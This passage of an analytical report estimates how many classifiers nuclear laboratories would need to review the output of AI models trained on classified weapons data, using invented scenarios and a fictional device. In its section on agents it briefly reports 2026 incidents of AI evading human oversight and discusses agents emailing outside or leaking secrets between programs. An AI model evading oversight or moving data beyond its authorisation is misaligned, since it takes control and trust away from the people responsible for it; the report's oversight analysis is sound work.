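Si Hammond, an NNSA computing official, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (December 2025), a request for information, asked companies how they could fine-tune, train and run models in classified settings. Such a request is an early step and does not commit the agency to buying anything.

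The Pentagon plans to have AI companies train separate military versions of their models on classified information, according to Engadget, which cites reporting by MIT Technology Review. Through a lawsuit, reporters have obtained some of the Pentagon's AI contracts, including one covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but many of the documents are heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

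Several facts that would affect review do not seem to be public, including whether any of these plans covers RD, which files o3 can open on Venado, how many answers it gives each day, and how the laboratories review those answers.

### Five ways to organize the review

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on its weapons reports. It has 5,000 users, who each receive 40 answers a day, and an average answer has 300 words. All these numbers are invented. The model then writes:

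5,000 × 40 × 300 = 60 million words a day

At 500 words per page, that is 120,000 pages. The laboratory could organize the review in at least five ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What reviewers read | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working papers only | Nobody, until a rule requires a review | Nothing at first | Secrets that the user has no need to know |
| Users as classifiers | The user | Every answer they receive | Secrets outside the user's expertise |
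| Central office | Full-time classifiers | Everything | Context from the user's project |
| Exit review | A classifier, when text leaves the system | Only text that leaves | Problems inside the system |
| Screening | Software, then classifiers | Flagged answers and a random sample | Unflagged secrets outside the sample |

Treating every answer as a working paper would take the least work, because a working paper needs no review for up to 180 days while it stays within the originating activity. But if the system keeps each answer as a separate file, 120,000 pages will reach the deadline every day after the first 180 days. The laboratory could delete old answers, though it would lose records that might help to trace a leak. Alternatively, a classifier might be able to mark the whole archive Secret RD in one decision.

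If every user were a derivative classifier, each would have 24 pages to review per day, which would take about an hour at 200 pages per eight-hour day. Users know their own projects best, but they also have an interest in finding that their results are unclassified. The laboratory would have to train and appoint 5,000 people, more than the 4,600 classifiers the whole department had in 2006. This would not save labor, since 5,000 people reviewing for an hour a day do the work of about 600 full-time reviewers.

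A central office would need the same 600 reviewers, more than the 534 classifiers at the department's headquarters in 2022. The reviewers would need permission to read about every program. If they checked each answer before the user saw it, they could stop secrets from reaching the wrong people inside the laboratory. But users would have to wait for answers, and most of the reviewers' decisions would be useless because the text would never leave the classified system.

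With exit review, a classifier reads only what someone wants to publish or move to a less protected system. If that is 1% of the text, it comes to 1,200 pages a day, which would take six reviewers. Of the options, exit review is closest to how laboratories treat simulation files. It cannot catch an engineer who reads a secret number in an answer and later types it from memory into an unclassified email. The rules require that email to be reviewed too, but the engineer may not realize it.

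Under current rules, software cannot replace the classifier who reviews answers leaving the system. Inside the system, using software to screen for RD in general would be almost pointless. If half of the 200,000 daily answers contained RD, software that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 104,000 answers, and 312 people would have to read them.

Screening makes more sense for something rarer, such as Top Secret information on a Secret system. Suppose one answer in 1,000, or 200 a day, contains such information. The same software would miss two of the 200 and flag about 10,200 answers a day, enough work for 31 reviewers.

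Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged answers would add little in this case. Reading 3,000 of them would take nine reviewers a full day. If they found no Top Secret information, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged answers contained any. But the software could still be missing up to about 190 Top Secret answers a day, out of only about 200. The laboratory would learn more by testing the software on answers already known to be Top Secret.

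### Which assumption matters most?

Only some of the invented inputs have published figures. OpenAI said that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to its models on Venado, according to the Albuquerque Journal, but the number of daily users could be lower. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people quickly became dependent on the tool, but he did not say how many answers it produced.

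The closest figure for review speed comes from Los Alamos, where each inspector may have covered about 330 pages a day. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, told Bartman that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's documents. If Clendenin meant the two million documents that are now searchable, that is about four per working day. At 19 pages each, the average in the department's inspections of 2000–2005, a cataloguer would cover 76 pages a day. Cataloguing is different work from classification, and the estimate may cover more than two million documents, but it suggests that 200 pages a day could be optimistic.

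The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Reviewers to read everything | Reviewers at the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 600 | 6 |
| 15,000 users | 1,800 | 18 |
| 330 pages per reviewer per day | 364 | 4 |
| 76 pages per reviewer per day | 1,579 | 16 |
| 0.1% of text leaves | 600 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10% of text leaves | 600 | 60 |

With 15,000 users and 330 pages a day, the laboratory would need about 1,090 reviewers to read everything, or 11 at the exit.

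The share of text that leaves matters most. There is no published figure for it, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower than 1%. It is also the input that a laboratory can influence most. Users could submit for review only the one paragraph they need from a ten-page answer. For work unrelated to weapons, they could also use an unclassified chatbot, like the one at Sandia, and email the result without a classifier's permission.

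In 2005, the department classified about 58,000 documents, or roughly 1.1 million pages if they were as long on average as the inspected ones. The imaginary users would receive 30 million pages in 250 working days, so reading everything would be about 27 times as much work. Exit review would cover 300,000 pages, a little over a quarter of the 2005 total. Some of those pages would replace documents that staff would have written and submitted anyway, so the extra work would be smaller.

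Other systems could have far more users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, had almost 1.7 million in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If a classified model had that many users, and they used it the way the imaginary engineers do, reviewing all its outputs would take 204,000 reviewers.

### One answer, several subject areas

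Six reviewers may be too few to cover the range of subjects, even if they can handle the number of pages. Suppose an engineer asks why the Lantern, the invented device from earlier sections, failed a cold-weather test. The model writes that the shutter oil thickened, that a factory change had made the collar's metal brittle, and that nobody noticed because the storeroom's alarm checks the device only once an hour.

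The answer covers weapon design, material production and site security. A classifier with authority over only weapon design can decide about the statement on the oil, but has to refer the other two statements to someone else. If three classifiers each review one statement, none of them considers what the whole answer reveals. One classifier would have to read the whole answer and ask the others about the parts outside his or her own authority.

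If the laboratory's work has ten subject areas and each classifier has authority in three, a classifier chosen at random can handle 30% of answers that involve one area. For answers that involve two areas, the chance falls to:

3/10 × 2/9 = 1/15, or about 7%

If an answer draws on three areas, the chance that a randomly chosen classifier knows all three is one in 120. The laboratory would not choose classifiers at random, but matching them to answers would help only partly, because six classifiers with three areas each could cover at most 18 of the 45 possible pairs of areas.

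A laboratory could instead divide the 1,200 pages among 120 part-time classifiers, at ten pages each. Nearly all classifiers already have another main job, and a larger group would make it easier to find someone who knows the subject. Training a few people to cover every subject would be hard, since broad authority at the department's headquarters requires more than 30 practical tests.

Engineers' reports probably cross fewer boundaries between programs than the outputs of a model trained on every program's reports, because engineers tend to write about what they work on.

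### Who is the author?

The rules for working papers give the author several duties, including marking the text and submitting it for review. A model cannot have these duties, so the laboratory has to assign them to a person.

The obvious choice is the engineer who asked the question, just as an engineer who runs a simulation is responsible for the output a computer calculates. However, the engineer who runs a simulation chose the inputs and can explain the results, while someone who asks a model about the Lantern may be unable to explain the answer.

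The team that trained the model knows which reports were in the training data but does not see the model's answers. The people who run the computer system could do the initial marking by having the system label every answer Secret RD automatically, but they would not know which answers a user wanted to keep or send elsewhere.

Making the user responsible is probably the most practical solution. The system could attach a list of any documents the model looked up, so that a classifier could check them.

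If the system automatically saves one engineer's answer in a library that other teams can search, the answer has probably left its originating activity and needs a review. The same might apply if the system stores an answer to save computing time and shows it to the next person who asks the same question.

### When agents write to each other

A person may never read most of what a model writes. AI agents can divide up a task and send each other messages, and the user sees only the final result. In its 2025 request, NNSA asked about cloud platforms for such agents. The Department of Energy also plans a searchable repository of models and agents for use across its own and NNSA's missions, so one program could use an agent that another built.

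Suppose an engineer asks for a plan to test the Lantern's shutter. One agent reads old test reports, another drafts a schedule and a third orders parts. They exchange 20 messages, each as long as an ordinary answer, before the plan is ready.

Each message counts as matter, so it needs protection as a working paper. If the messages stay on the classified system and the laboratory deletes them within 180 days, the rules probably do not require anyone to review them. If every answer involved 20 messages, reviewing them would raise the number of reviewers a central office needs from 600 to 12,600, but exit review would still need only six.

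This works only if agents cannot send anything out themselves. If the third agent could email a supplier, it might ask for an oil that "still lets the shutter close in four seconds". A person would have to approve every outgoing message, and a derivative classifier would have to review any that might contain RD. Instructing the agents to ask for approval would not be enough. Lawrence mentions several high-profile incidents in 2026 in which AI evaded human oversight. A network without an outside connection, like the one at Los Alamos, is a much stronger barrier.

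Agents could also move secrets between programs inside the system. An agent working for the shutter team might send the closing time to an agent working for the collar team, where nobody needs it. Labels on documents would not stop an agent from passing on what it had learned in training.

If the final plan goes to a classifier, the agents' messages may be the only record of where a number came from, so the laboratory should keep them until it has decided what to do with the plan, even if nobody reads them before then.

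### Objections to exit review

Exit review does not enforce need-to-know, the rule that people may see only the secrets their work requires. An ordinary simulation rarely causes this problem, since engineers mostly get results about devices they already work on, but a model trained on all the laboratory's reports could give any user information about any program.

Terrier's developers had to solve the problem of need-to-know before they could launch it, and Bartman reports that they did. A search tool can check whether a user may open a document before showing any of it, but a trained model can't do this because it has no separate documents to check.

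With Chandler, the three laboratories want to benefit from each other's data without sharing the files, and the researchers hope to ensure that the model will not "memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it", according to Sandia Lab News. This would help protect information that is sensitive mainly because of its exact wording, but Restricted Data is still restricted when it is paraphrased.

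Supporters of exit review could reply that most of the alternatives do not solve this problem either. Marking an answer correctly does not protect the secret once a user has read it, and a derivative classifier decides only how sensitive a text is, not who needs it. Review would help only if it took place before the answer appeared, which would require either hundreds of reviewers or very reliable software. Controlling access earlier, by limiting what the model learns in training, seems better. But if a laboratory insists on training one model on all its data for all its users, exit review is not enough.

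Another objection is that the classified system would fill up with harmless text marked Secret RD. The Pentagon already has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages of sensitive material, and its deputy secretary complained in a memo of "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to Lawrence. The 5,000 hypothetical users would receive that many pages in less than five years.

Most of this text would not be worth reviewing, however. Engineers who lose an answer can usually ask the question again, but they can't usually replace a lost report from an old test. Anyone who wants to use an answer elsewhere can request a review then, but people on the unclassified network can't request a review of an answer they don't know exists.

 

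Keeping all the answers could also affect later models. NNSA (2025) announced that it wants to develop "self-improving AI models" with industry and universities. It did not say what the models would learn from, but saved answers would be an easy source. In under two days, the imaginary users would receive as much text as Sandia's initial set of 150 million tokens, or roughly 110 million words. If the laboratory trained its next model on unreviewed answers, false statements about the Lantern could soon outnumber the true ones in the original reports. Deleting answers unless a user chooses to keep them would reduce both problems.

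Tired reviewers are a more serious concern, because mistakes are hardest to undo when an answer is released. A reviewer who covers 200 pages a day reads about 333 answers of average length. If nearly all of them are harmless, the reviewer may start approving them after a glance, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Generating text is also much easier than reviewing it, so users could submit far more than they did when they had to write everything themselves.

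Faster engineering would add to the pressure. NNSA (2026) reports that AI and 3D printing helped it develop a test vehicle called Aires Tide seven times faster than it could have with traditional manufacturing. Suppose a project takes 70 weeks, including seven weeks of classification review. If everything except the review becomes seven times faster, the project takes 16 weeks, and the review's share of the schedule rises from 10% to 44%. Managers would then have a strong reason to ask classifiers to hurry.

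Reading everything would tire reviewers more, since they would face 100 times as many pages. At the exit, a laboratory can limit how many pages each user submits and how many each reviewer reads. It can also test reviewers by adding answers it knows are classified, then removing them before anything leaves the system. With three tests a day, each reviewer would see 750 a year. A reviewer who missed 1% of secrets would fail seven or eight, while one who missed 5% would fail 37 or 38, so the laboratory could tell them apart. The tests would also let reviewers see secrets more often, which might help them notice the real ones.
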